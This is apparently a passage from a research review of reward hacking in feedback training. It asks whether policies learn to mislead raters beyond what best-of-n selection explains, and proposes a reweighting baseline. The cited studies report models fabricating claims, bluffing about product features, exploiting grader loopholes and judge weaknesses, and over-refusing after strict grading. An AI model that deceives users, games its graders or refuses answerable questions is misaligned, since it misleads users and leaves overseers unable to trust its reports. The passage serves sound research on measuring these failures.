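The human data give this some support. Under the general reward, raters misjudged 40.8 percent of the base policy's answers. If half of those answers were right, the raters' J was 1 − 2 × 0.408, or about 0.18. The same calculation gives about 0.14 for the task-specific reward. The raters had the passage and still did only slightly better than chance, so using a reward model without the passage to represent a hurried reader was not a wild exaggeration. By the end of training, the raters' J had fallen to about 0.04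 under the general reward and −0.17 under the task-specific reward. A reward based on new verdicts like those in the task-specific setting would have pushed correctness down.

The analogy is weaker for the policy. A model whose work is too hard for its raters to check usually has access to the relevant material, so it may be able to answer correctly or report that it can't. The policy in the disputed experiment couldn't see most of the story, and the task required it to choose an option and defend it, so it couldn't admit ignorance. Its bluffing is therefore poor evidence of how a policy would behave if it could answer truthfully.

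*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separates the two kinds of ignorance. It used Llama shopping assistants trained for immediate user satisfaction. The user wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the price. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or didn't tell it either way. The assistant could say that it didn't know.

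When the assistant had not been told whether the product had the feature, the share of responses claiming it did rose from 20.9 percent before training to 84.5 percent after. When the assistant had been told the product lacked the feature, the share still rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. Ignorance therefore made the problem somewhat worse but was not necessary for it. Across the three equally common conditions, the share of claims that matched the assistant's information fell from 71 to 44 percent. Estimates of the model's internal beliefs changed much less than its claims did, so Liang and colleagues concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

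This is better evidence for the defender's point than the question-answering result, because accuracy could have stayed high but fell. It still doesn't measure approval by new raters, and a language model, not a person, classified the claims. Users' satisfaction is also a different target from an annotator's verdict on correctness, a distinction that Chandna, Fluri and Carroll want to preserve.

A more extreme case removes correctness from the reward altogether. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded Qwen models only for how far they shifted a listener's beliefs. On one test set, with a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about 1 per game to more than 6 after 100 training steps. That reward was a measure of persuasion rather than a noisy measure of quality. Approval from a reward model that judges arguments about a story it can't read,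 or from a rater who has three minutes for 5,000 tokens, is closer to that kind of reward than its designers may have intended.

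## Whether the gap exceeds what selection alone would produce

Approval can rise faster than correctness even when the policy is not trained, because selecting among its answers changes the raters' error rates. A widening gap must be larger than selection alone would produce to count as evidence that the policy has learned to mislead raters.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what to expect under each explanation as optimization pressure grows and new raters judge the outputs. It splits noise into errors that new raters repeat and errors they don't.

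| Explanation | Approval | Correctness | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise peculiar to the reward model | Rises with correctness | Rises, then levels off | Hardly changes |
| Noise that new raters share | Rises | Rises more slowly or stays flat | Rises |
| Distribution shift | Rises, then may fall as outputs become odd | Rises, then may fall | Can move either way |
| Learned misleading | Rises | Can rise, stay flat or fall | Rises |
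| Amplified rater bias | Rises | Can rise, stay flat or fall | Rises |

A run with rising approval, flat correctness and a rising false positive rate fits every row except the first, at least over part of training. The false negative rate adds little evidence, because clearer explanations and a bias toward confident prose should both make raters reject fewer correct answers.

The shape of the curves doesn't establish whether the gap exceeds what selection alone would produce, either. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculates exactly how best-of-n affects a policy with five possible answers. When the score overrates a rare and poor answer, average quality rises from 0.31 to 0.68 as n grows, then falls toward 0.10. Quality falls from the start if the score instead overrates the policy's most common answer. Selection alone produces both curves. *Inference-Time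 Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n leads to reward hacking once n is large enough, so a late fall in correctness isn't evidence that training caused it.

The timing of a sudden jump in false positives depends heavily on the details of training, so the jump may not mark the moment when a policy discovers a trick. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with a loophole in the grading, and noted when at least half of the outputs exploited it. Some policies that used the loophole more often before training took longer to reach that point. The timing also changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of samples per problem, and it varied when the same run was repeated.

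### A rising false positive rate without any learning

Suppose a base policy gets half of its answers right, and a rater approves 60 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. The rater always gives the same answer the same verdict. Approval and correctness therefore both start at 50 percent.

Best-of-4 draws four answers and returns one that the rater approves, if there is one. The rater rejects all four with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent, so approval rises to 93.75 percent. Among approved answers 60 percent are right, and among rejected ones 40 percent are. Therefore

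correctness = 0.9375 × 0.60 + 0.0625 × 0.40 = 58.75 percent

Wrong answers now make up 41.25 percent of what the developer returns. Wrong and approved answers make up 0.9375 × 0.40, or 37.5 percent, which gives

false positive rate = 37.5 / 41.25 ≈ 91 percent

The false positive rate has more than doubled and the gap has grown from zero to 35 points, although the policy hasn't changed and has written no new kind of answer. So a rising false positive rate on the optimized verdicts is not by itself evidence that a policy has learned to mislead.

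*T1* (2025) and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derive general formulas for this kind of calculation. If p is the base policy's correctness, τ the share of right answers that the rater approves and a the share of all answers that the rater approves, then

correctness after best-of-n = (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) × pτ/a + (1 − a)ⁿ × p(1 − τ)/(1 − a)

As the number of draws n grows, the second term vanishes and correctness approaches its maximum, pτ/a, which is 60 percent in the example. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same argument about resampling programs until one passes an incomplete set of tests.

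Correctness still rises by almost 9 points in the example, but selection alone can also produce a truly flat curve because real questions differ in difficulty. Every case in the table starts from the same averages and uses the same rater.

| Case | Approval | Correctness | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Best-of-4, every question answered correctly half the time | 93.8% | 58.8% | 91% |
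| Best-of-4, half the questions answered correctly 90% of the time and half 10% | 92.8% | 53.2% | 88% |
| Best-of-4, half the questions always answered correctly and half never | 92.2% | 50% | 87% |

In the last row, correctness can't change because no question has both right and wrong answers to choose between, but the rater still approves more than twice as many of the wrong answers. Wen and colleagues restricted the false positive rate to questions that both policies got wrong, which removes the effect of a changing set of questions but not this effect of selection.

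Measurements on real models show that selection can add little correctness. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) applied best-of-32 to grade-school math problems, of which the model solved 21 percent in a single try. Selection raised this to 77 percent with a perfect checker, but only to 29 percent when the researchers flipped 30 percent of the checker's verdicts. The formula would give 38 percent if all problems were equally hard, and differences in difficulty would lower the result, consistent with the shortfall. With a checker that tested only format, correctness stayed at 21 percent.

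Hard questions also account for a growing share of the errors. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1 percent of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. If half of the answers to a question pass, about 1 percent of the passing answers are wrong, but if only one in 50 passes, about half are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that the expected share of false positives rises with the number of tries it takes for an answer to first pass. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers found the same trend.

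These figures come from the same verdicts that selected the answers. New raters whose mistakes are unrelated to the first rater's would bring the false positive rate back to 40 percent. If they instead repeat the first rater's verdict on half of the best-of-4 answers in the original example and judge the rest independently, they approve 73 percent, with a false positive rate of 65 percent. That 25-point rise is slightly more than the 18 to 24 points that Wen and colleagues measured. New raters are therefore necessary, but we still need to know how much selection alone would raise the false positive rate.

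### The selection baseline

A researcher can estimate this from the base policy. The selection baseline is the approval and correctness to expect if training had only reweighted, by reward, the answers that the base policy already wrote. It takes four steps:

1. Draw many answers to each question from the base policy and score them with the training reward.
2. Weight each answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward, and choose the β at which the weighted mean reward equals the mean reward of the trained checkpoint on the same questions.
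3. Draw answers according to these weights, mix them with the checkpoint's answers and give them to new raters who don't know which is which.
4. Score both sets against the answer key, and compare approval, correctness and both error rates.

This comparison is a proposal. No published study appears to have run it with human raters and an independent standard of correctness.

The exponential weights come from the formula that Shapira and colleagues use for ideal training. They imply a strict limit on what selection can do. For two answers y and y′ to the same question,

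π_trained(y) / π_trained(y′) = π_base(y) / π_base(y′) × e^(β(r(y) − r(y′)))

If a right and a wrong answer to the same question earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their relative frequency stays the same. Reweighting therefore can't make the wrong answer more common relative to the right one. If the wrong answer does become relatively more common in a trained policy, something other than reweighting has happened.

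This suggests a check that needs no raters. For each question, a researcher can group answers by reward and test whether the share of right answers within a group has fallen since training began. In the best-of-4 example, the rater's verdict is the reward, and 60 percent of approved answers are right both before and after selection. Questions must be checked separately because selection yields more approved answers to the hard ones. In the case with 90 and 10 percent questions, this alone lowers the share of approved answers that are right from 60 to 55 percent when all questions are pooled.

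The phrase "beyond reweighting" can mislead. Wahi points out that a language model ordinarily gives every possible text some probability, however small. Every trained policy is therefore, in a loose sense, a reweighting of its base policy. The baseline tests the narrower claim that the weights depend on reward alone.

### Why the match should be on reward

Under best-of-n, KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of that growth comes from changes unrelated to reward, such as a shift in habitual phrasing that does not affect the reward model's score. They concluded that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare the two methods.

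A small distance can also widen the gap between score and quality when a larger one narrows it. In Wahi's example, three answers start out equally likely and the score overrates one of them. Shifting probability away from that answer, a distance of 0.28 nats, cuts the gap from 0.33 to 0.15. Shifting probability toward it, a distance of only 0.013 nats, raises the gap to 0.40.

Matching on KL would often be impossible anyway, because a reinforcement learning policy can easily end up more than 100 nats from its base policy. Best-of-n would need about 10⁴⁹ draws to reach a distance of 112 nats.

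Human judgments give some support for matching on reward. Stiennon and colleagues report, without showing the data, that labelers rated best-of-n summaries and a trained policy's summaries about equally good when their average reward was the same, although the trained policy had moved further from its base. This is the nearest precedent for the proposed match, but it concerns only approval. It also uses best-of-n rather than exponential weights, though the difference may matter little. In Wahi's five-answer example, best-of-50 and exponential weighting with β = 20 both give an average score of 0.92 and an average quality of 0.40.

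Reward is still an imperfect basis for comparing best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted the simulated rater's score against the reward model's, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike than when plotted against KL divergence. But reinforcement learning at first showed the larger gap between the two scores, and later reached a higher peak on the simulated rater's score. A single checkpoint could therefore show an excess gap that a later one would not, so a researcher should compare several.

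### What the base policy's samples can miss

The samples used to estimate the baseline limit its reliability, because strong reweighting puts most of the weight on a few answers. If rewards for a question follow a normal distribution, reweighting to raise the mean by 2 standard deviations leaves 600 draws with about as much information as 11 unweighted ones. Raising it by 3 standard deviations requires about 8,100 draws to match the information in one unweighted draw.

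Rare answers cause a worse problem. Suppose the base policy writes a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 draws, and this kind earns 10 points more than any other. At β = 1, exact reweighting would turn it into 69 percent of all outputs. A researcher who draws 600 answers has a 94 percent chance of never seeing it. The estimated baseline would then be too low, and the checkpoint's heavy use of such answers would look like something new.

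The number of draws used to build the baseline can change the result. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained by reinforcement learning to put the right objects in the right places. With 128 draws per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved 3 that the trained model did not. With 1,024 draws, the base model solved half of those 20. A baseline built on 128 draws would have counted all 20 as beyond the base model's reach.

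Training can also reach rare outputs in stages. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds that a policy learns a new action once the run has included enough groups of attempts in which that action won. Those attempts come from the current policy, which changes during the run. Suppose a trick combines two independent habits, each of which appears in one in 1,000 of the base policy's answers. The base policy then produces the trick once in a million answers. Once training has raised the first habit to one answer in two, the trick appears once in 2,000, often enough to be reinforced.

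Training can spread a trick that succeeds on a few questions to others, as Deng and colleagues' simulation of training assumes. Selection carries nothing over between questions, so the trick has to occur again on each one. An excess over the baseline may therefore mean only that the trained policy has generalized something the base policy did occasionally.

For these reasons a researcher should report how the baseline changes as the number of draws grows. If the excess keeps shrinking, the sample is still too small. The researcher should also report separately any questions on which no β reaches the checkpoint's reward. On those questions the checkpoint writes answers that score higher than anything in the sample, but the baseline can't predict how raters would judge them.

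### The closest experiments

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran best-of-256 and reinforcement learning against the same reward models. Their policies had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and they used two larger reward models as a proxy for true quality. They measured the unbacked share of each gain, which is the fraction of the rise in reward that the larger models did not confirm. The table shows this share for both methods at 4 nats, near the most best-of-256 can reach, and for the trained policies after all 600 steps. A negative share means that quality rose by more than the reward.

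| Policy and reward model | Best-of-n, 4 nats | Reinforcement learning, 4 nats | Reinforcement learning, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen reward | 24% | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen policy, Llama reward | 28% | −14% | 43% |
| Llama policy, Qwen reward | 37% | 45% | 61% |
| Llama policy, Llama reward | 34% | 17% | 66% |

At equal KL divergence, training had a lower unbacked share than selection in three of the four pairings, so training is not inherently more exploitative. But this compares selection near its limit with training at an early stage. After 600 steps, the policies had diverged from their starting points by 112 to 261 nats.

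The content of the outputs gives a stronger hint of learning. Wang and colleagues removed features such as headings and bullet points from the outputs, one at a time, and rescored what remained. With the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35 percent of the unbacked reward at the end of training, up from a negative contribution at step 100. Under best-of-n, formatting contributed nothing. They conclude that the policy learned the strategy through reinforcement learning. That may be right, but the final policy was also under far more optimization pressure than best-of-256, and stronger selection might have begun to favor formatting too. Comparing the two methods at equal reward would help to separate these explanations.

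Other changes were large but gave weaker evidence of an effect beyond selection. Policies trained against the Llama reward model stopped answering many factual questions and instead explained how to look up the answer. The share left unanswered rose from 10 to 67 percent for the Qwen policy and from 21 to 98 percent for the Llama policy. Since the base policies already did this fairly often, strongly reweighting their existing responses could in principle produce the whole increase.

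Bhatnagar's study is closer to the proposal in other ways, because people judged the outputs. For each of 398 prompts, a vision-language model picked the best of 16 images from the base model, and labelers compared it with a single image from the trained model. They found the trained model ahead by 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another. On the images from the first check, an automatic judge similar to the training reward gave almost twice the human difference, while one similar to the model that picked the images showed no difference. When training is compared with a selection baseline, an automatic judge can therefore create an apparent excess if it resembles the reward, or hide a real one if it resembles the selector.

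The human difference came mostly from prompts that specify where objects should be. On other prompts, a person looking through three images from the base model found a correct one about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. An average excess can therefore come from a large effect on one type of question and none on the rest. However, the study can't test for misleading outputs, because its labelers' judgments defined correctness and it didn't measure approval separately.

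Bhatnagar's design also offers practical lessons. He fixed the main test before generating any test images, and calculated intervals by resampling whole prompts because outputs for the same prompt resemble each other. In the human checks, each labeler judged both images for a prompt, so a strict labeler affected both models equally. This pairing suits images better than arguments, where reading one answer may reveal the flaw in another. For text, it is safer to give each rater answers from both sources but to different questions.

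The number of judgments required is a serious obstacle. Estimating a difference in approval to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes about 770 outputs from each source, assuming independent verdicts and approval near 50 percent. Estimating a difference in false positive rates as precisely takes a similar number of wrong outputs from each source. Uneven weights widen the interval further, because the baseline may draw the same few answers repeatedly.

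### Reading an excess

Without a baseline, even the largest effects in the human evidence are hard to interpret. For example, the false positive rate rose from 47 to 70 percent under Wen and colleagues' general reward. Suppose that a rater accepts an argument when the overall impression it makes passes some threshold, and that impressions and rewards are jointly normal across the base policy's arguments for the same wrong answer. Best-of-16 sampling raises the reward by about 1.8 standard deviations, so a correlation of only about one third between reward and impression would be enough to produce that rise.

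That correlation is plausible. In programming, the reward's correlation with human judgments was 0.59, although that figure covers right and wrong programs together. So selection among arguments that the base policy could already write might explain the whole rise, or only a small part of it. How much it explains depends on how far training raised the reward and how closely the reward followed raters' impressions of wrong answers. The baseline would account for both.

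If the checkpoint's false positive rate were still clearly higher than the baseline's with enough samples and new raters, raters would be approving its wrong answers more often than wrong base-policy answers that earned the same reward. Neither noise in a fixed pool of answers nor a shared bias that acts only through reward could explain that difference. Training would have changed the answers in some way that affects raters' judgments but that the reward does not capture.

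We could not tell from the excess alone what kind of change produced it. It might be an extremal effect, in which the policy drifts toward much longer answers than the base policy ever wrote and raters approve them because they run out of time. Or the policy might have learned to invent statistics because invented statistics had repeatedly got wrong answers past a checker. Either change would raise approval of wrong answers above the baseline, and the increase could be any size.

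Training may have made the policy better at misleading raters even if the gap is no larger than selection alone would produce. If the reward model tracks persuasiveness closely, a policy earns more reward as it gets better at defending wrong answers. Matching on reward then selects equally persuasive answers from the base policy, so the two sets fool raters equally often. In that case, training has made the policy's typical wrong answer harder to reject, but using selection instead would have misled people just as much.

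## Whether rater errors carry over to new questions and new raters

Raters may approve a policy's wrong answers because they made chance mistakes, or because the policy has learned something that regularly causes raters to miss errors. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the questions, the raters or both, and checking whether the same kinds of mistakes recur.

### A second rater for the selected answers

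In the best-of-4 example, the rater approves 60 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. Selection leaves a set of answers of which 58.75 percent are right, and the rater approves 93.75 percent of them, a gap of 35 points. Suppose a second rater with the same error rates now judges that set, and that the two raters' mistakes are unrelated once we know whether an answer is right. The second rater approves

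0.5875 × 0.60 + 0.4125 × 0.40 = 51.75 percent

The gap is now −7 points. It is negative because raters with these error rates understate accuracy whenever more than half the answers are right. Compared with the base policy, the second rater's approval is about 2 points higher and correctness is almost 9 points higher, so only the rater who did the selecting gave inflated approval.

Real raters share some mistakes. If new raters repeat the first rater's verdict on a share s of the selected answers and judge the rest independently, their false positive rate in percent is

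40 + s × (91 − 40)

A researcher can also calculate s from measured rates by dividing the rise in the new raters' false positive rate by the rise in the original rater's. A value near 0 means that the errors were specific to the original rater, and a value near 1 means that nearly everyone makes them. For questions, the researcher instead divides the rise on new questions by the rise on training questions.

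The two tests respond differently to different errors.

| Error | Same rater, new questions | New rater, same questions |
|---|---|---|
| A slip on one answer | Disappears | Disappears |
| One rater's taste, such as a liking for long answers | Remains | Disappears |
| A common mistake about one fact, such as Australia's capital | Disappears | Remains |
| A weakness that raters share, such as not checking quotations | Remains | Remains |

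If a trained policy still has a wider gap between approval and correctness on new questions with new raters, noise alone can't explain it. The policy must have learned something that works on many questions and many people. That could equally be a trick for getting wrong answers accepted or a confident tone that everyone overrates, so the gap doesn't show that the policy targeted its raters.

### What policies learned from graders with known errors

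Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, give the most detailed evidence on new questions. They did 814 reinforcement learning runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The policies had to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know." An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Each run used 750 training questions and ended with a test on about 750 others. Some graders followed an answer key, and some were language models. In other graders, Yue and Vance placed the errors by hand, so they knew exactly what pattern, if any, the policy could learn.

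One of these graders made errors with no pattern. It accepted a fixed 35 percent of wrong answers, chosen by a hash function, which turns each question and answer into an arbitrary number. After training, it accepted 83 to 85 percent of its policy's wrong answers to the training questions, so the false positive rate on those questions more than doubled. On new questions the rate was 35 to 36 percent, the level expected by chance, because the policy had memorized rewarded mistakes one question at a time.

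The policy had sometimes given these wrong answers before training. Among wrong answers that a model had given in 2 to 7 of 32 samples before training, 21 to 26 percent became its final answer if the grader rewarded them, compared with 0.5 percent if it did not. Memorizing also required repeated training on the same question. In a separate set of runs with a lenient judge, the share of wrong answers that earned a reward rose by 12 percentage points the first time the run returned to a question, and by 24 to 28 points by the fifth visit. In a run that uses each question once, the policy has little chance to memorize this kind of noise.

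Errors about a whole kind of question, however, did carry over to new questions. The training set included twelve questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama already answered correctly. A Qwen judge on a strict setting rejected eleven of those answers. Llama had also known the capitals of 187 other former states outside the training set, but after training it said "I don't know" to 98 percent of them. The judge's rejections came from the strict setting rather than ignorance of the subject. It gave "Rome" a 96 percent chance of being right for the Roman Republic, but on this setting it accepted only answers it rated above 98 percent.

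To test whether the twelve verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance copied the judge's rejections from a more lenient setting into a fixed grader and changed only those twelve. Llama refused 5 percent of the unseen former-state capital questions it could originally answer when the grader accepted all twelve, and 90 percent when it rejected them. Across three runs of each kind, the ranges were 0 to 13 percent and 79 to 100 percent. Refusals on present-day capitals stayed at 2 percent or less. On a stricter setting, rejecting four of the twelve raised refusals from 31 to 85 percent. When the researchers blocked "I don't know," policies trained by strict judges correctly answered 90 to 95 percent of the former-state questions they had refused, so they had not forgotten the capitals.

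This clearly shows that a few verdicts can teach a general rule, but the verdicts were false rejections, which lower approval. A closer parallel to a rising false positive rate comes from a grader that accepted right answers and also accepted wrong answers of at least five words 80 percent of the time. The tendency toward longer answers carried over to new questions in all 8 runs.

Yue and Vance put the different errors on one scale, dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions.

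| What the grader's errors followed | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Nothing (acceptances placed by a hash) | 1% |
| One judge's own acceptances of wrong answers | 9% |
| Acceptances that judges have in common | 26% |
| Length of the answer | 67% |
| Kind of question | 77 to 87% |

The second and third rows come from the same judges. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did, but on new questions only 3 points more often. This comparison leaves out any errors the judges share. When the researchers compared the judges with graders that made random errors, 26 percent of the effect carried over to new questions, and the form of the answer and the kind of question explained most of the shared part. In these experiments, then, errors that carried over to new questions were more likely than other errors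 to carry over to new judges.

Accurate verdicts on single answers hardly carried over either. Feedback from graders that had the right answers corrected only about one more answer in a hundred on new questions than feedback from a grader based on the policy's own most frequent answers. Approval is therefore easier to raise than correctness on new factual questions, because a policy can apply a habit such as writing at length to any question, while learning one fact rarely helps it with another. The difference should be smaller for mathematics or reading comprehension, where a better method of solving problems can also carry over.

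The policies also distinguished more sharply between types of question than their graders did. One judge, an OLMo model, rejected 84 percent of Llama's right answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day ones. The policy it trained refused 89 percent of questions about former states and 5 percent of those about present-day ones. Similarly, if human raters are somewhat too trusting of answers with quotations, a policy might learn to quote in nearly every answer.

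There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to RLHF. All of the judges were language models. The answers were only a few words long, too short to contain fabricated evidence or a tangled argument, so the experiment could not show a policy becoming more persuasive. Training was also light, with 120 steps, changes to only a small set of added weights, and a penalty for moving away from the base model. Without the penalty, 22 to 94 percent of answers on new questions changed, compared with 8 to 17 percent with it, so the clear separation between memorized errors and general ones may depend on the training setup. Three smaller models showed the same pattern, but doubts about kinds of question spread more weakly. Yue and Vance also tried a version with open-ended requests, but the judges' mistaken rejections did not cluster by category, so there was no pattern to test.

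### Wrong answers shown to a new judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) changed both the questions and the judge. The policies were small Qwen models that solved grade-school math problems, and the judge, a language model that saw each solution but not the correct answer, supplied the reward. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller of two policies, acceptance on problems outside the training set rose from 57 to 91 percent while correctness fell from 33 to 25 percent. Acceptance on such problems rose in all 11 policy-judge pairings for which Wang recorded it. The policies had therefore found regular weaknesses in their judges, not just memorized lucky answers.

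Wang then gave wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges to a Llama judge that had not been used to train those policies. Wang measured the change in the Llama judge's false positive rate as a fraction of the gap between its starting rate and 100 percent. For answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge, the change was 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other, so these answers hardly fooled the new judge. For answers that had fooled the two stronger judges, it was 0.07 to 0.36. If a judge initially accepted 45 percent of wrong answers, a change of 0.36 would raise that to about 65 percent.

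In Wang's counts of error types, simple arithmetic slips were about as common under the weakest judge as under the strongest. This doesn't support the most obvious version of the plausible idea that deceiving a better judge takes errors that are harder for anyone to spot. Some of the errors that seemed to transfer from the strongest judge were also right answers that the scoring program had misread as wrong. Wang cites an experiment by Zhou in which errors did carry over between families of judges, so the amount of transfer probably depends on the particular models.

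Other evidence suggests that model judges share weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained against one model judge could learn a systematic strategy that also worked on others. In the experiment with capitals, four judges from different developers rejected many of the same right answers. When one judge rejected an answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time. Yue and Vance replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five. The vote was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but on the strict setting it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers about former states, and the policies refused to answer 85 and 95 percent of the questions about unseen capitals.

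The choice of new raters determines what a test can show. Raters recruited the same way as the original ones will probably share many of their weaknesses, so a gap between approval and correctness that persists with them may still disappear with raters who have more time or expertise.

### Noise and bias in human raters

If most human errors were independent slips, new raters would remove most of the inflated gap. Two recent studies suggest that slips are very common but not all harmless.

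Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. They used PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is, both on 100-point scales. The same person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9 percent of 683 similar pairs in PRISM and 35.7 percent of 673 in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure is higher partly because similarity was defined more loosely there, but even among PluriHarms requests with the same meaning, 16.7 percent of pairs differed by more than 30 points. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which a stable preference could not explain.

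However, the less consistent PluriHarms participants gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent ones. Removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. An average of everyone's ratings would therefore still lean toward permissiveness. Part of the difference in ratings might be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent. The ratings concern preferences and harm, so Ghafouri and colleagues also had no answer key, and their data can't show that the less consistent people were wrong.

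Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold the preferences that RLHF collects. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, labeled as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better. The workers missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps, a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

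That figure is weaker evidence against the raters than it seems. In 34.5 percent of the swapped trials, the explanation still described the response the person had picked, so the original choice still had some influence even though the person didn't object. In 21 percent, people justified the swapped response by its own content, and in most of the rest their explanations were too vague to classify. A person can miss a swap and still have had a good reason for the first choice. The page also showed only one response, which made the swap harder to notice than on many rating platforms.

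The workers' agreement with earlier raters says more about noise. Their choices matched the existing labels, which came from Anthropic's preference data, only 56.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Suppose that each pair has a better response and that the workers and the earlier raters err independently at the same rate e. Then

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.561

which gives e ≈ 0.33, or about one wrong choice in three. Shared errors would raise agreement, so agreement this low leaves little room for a strong bias that both groups had in common on most pairs. A weak one could still matter once a reward model has learned from many labels.

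Noise in the labels can also produce a systematic bias in the reward. Wu trained reward models on the same dataset after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some of the pairs. Swapping half of the pairs at random leaves no information about which response people preferred, yet a small reward model trained on such labels still ranked responses partly by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. In best-of-64 selection with reward models trained on half-swapped labels, the reward kept rising with the number of draws, but the selected responses did not score higher under a model trained on the original labels.

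A policy trained on such a reward could learn to write long answers, and the experiment with the five-word threshold suggests that this habit would carry over to new questions. New raters would approve more of its wrong answers only if they also overrate long answers. Random human error can therefore give the policy a general habit without widening the gap between approval and correctness.

The effect of label errors depends on which pairs are mislabeled as well as how many. In Wu's experiments, swapping a random 30 percent of labels reversed about 20 percent of the small reward model's preferences on new pairs, while swapping the labels on the 30 percent of pairs that were hardest to tell apart reversed about 40 percent. People are presumably most likely to mislabel those hard pairs, so an average error rate may understate the damage.

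### Applying the test to the human study

The raters in the main human study, by Wen and colleagues, had not supplied the labels behind either question-answering reward, yet their false positive rates rose by about 24 percentage points in both settings. If the policies had found only errors specific to their reward models, these rates should have stayed about the same.

The general reward is the more demanding test because its labels came from Chatbot Arena users comparing replies to their own prompts, not from people checking claims about a story. The false positive rate still rose as much as it did under the task-specific reward. Whatever the policy learned carried over to different people doing a different task, which is hard to explain by noise in the labels.

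It is less clear that the policy learned a weakness from the people who supplied the labels. The reward models had no access to the story and the new raters had little time to read it, so both had to rely on how the argument sounded. They could miss the same errors for these different reasons, without any human bias passing between them.

Raters with more time might not share this weakness. The dataset's answer key came from the combined judgments of three to five people who had no time limit, so careful readers could identify the right answers as a group, though they had not first read a persuasive argument for the wrong one. If untimed raters rejected the trained policy's arguments as often as the base policy's, the shared weakness would be lack of time rather than a taste for the policy's style.

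In programming, the raters were not entirely new, because the pilot study that informed the reward drew on the same participants. But they wrote their own tests, which the policy had not encountered in training, so it can't have memorized the results of particular tests.

The programming data also allow a rough estimate of how much raters' errors overlap. The raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with correctness and 0.63 with one another. If two raters' errors were independent once we know whether a program is right, their verdicts could be correlated only through correctness, and the correlation would be

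0.49 × 0.49 ≈ 0.24

The actual figure is more than twice as high. After removing the part due to correctness, the remaining correlation between raters is

(0.63 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.51

So these raters agreed on a great deal besides whether programs were correct. This agreement may reflect how easy a program's faults are to find, rather than a bias in the ordinary sense. Nearly everyone will accept a program that fails one obscure test out of 34, although it counts as wrong, and nobody will accept one that crashes at once. Such differences raise the correlation, and they also make errors carry over to new raters, because a policy that moves from crashing programs to nearly working ones will win more approval from almost anyone who tests programs in this way.

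In the preference data, people who compared chatbot responses barely agreed with earlier raters, whereas people who ran tests on programs made many of the same errors. A second panel of raters might therefore remove much of an inflated gap when the task is to choose the nicer reply, but very little when the task is to find a bug.

Wen and colleagues could not calculate the share of errors that carried over, because the raters who provided the original labels never judged the trained policy's answers. A new study could split one pool of raters in two, train the reward model on one half's verdicts, and have both halves judge the base and trained policies on training questions and new ones. If the false positive rate rose by 50 percentage points with the original half and 25 with the new half, each with a margin of error of 5 points, the estimated share carried over would be 0.5, give or take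 about 0.11. Adding a small group of experts with no time limit would separate errors that most people make from errors that people make only in a hurry.

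## Whether the policy adapts to the person judging it

A policy can learn habits that win approval from many raters without adapting to any one of them. People who call feedback training adversarial often mean, more specifically, that the policy finds a weakness in its judge and targets it. Whether anyone has observed this depends on what counts as targeting.

### What makes a failure adversarial

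Manheim and Garrabrant define regressional and extremal Goodhart statistically, but they define adversarial Goodhart by the presence of an agent with its own goals. One objection is that mixing two types of definition makes it impossible to show that the categories are mutually exclusive. Another is that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful. In the dispute about raters, figures for approval and correctness can reveal a statistical effect, but they can't establish that a case is adversarial because they don't measure an agent's goals.

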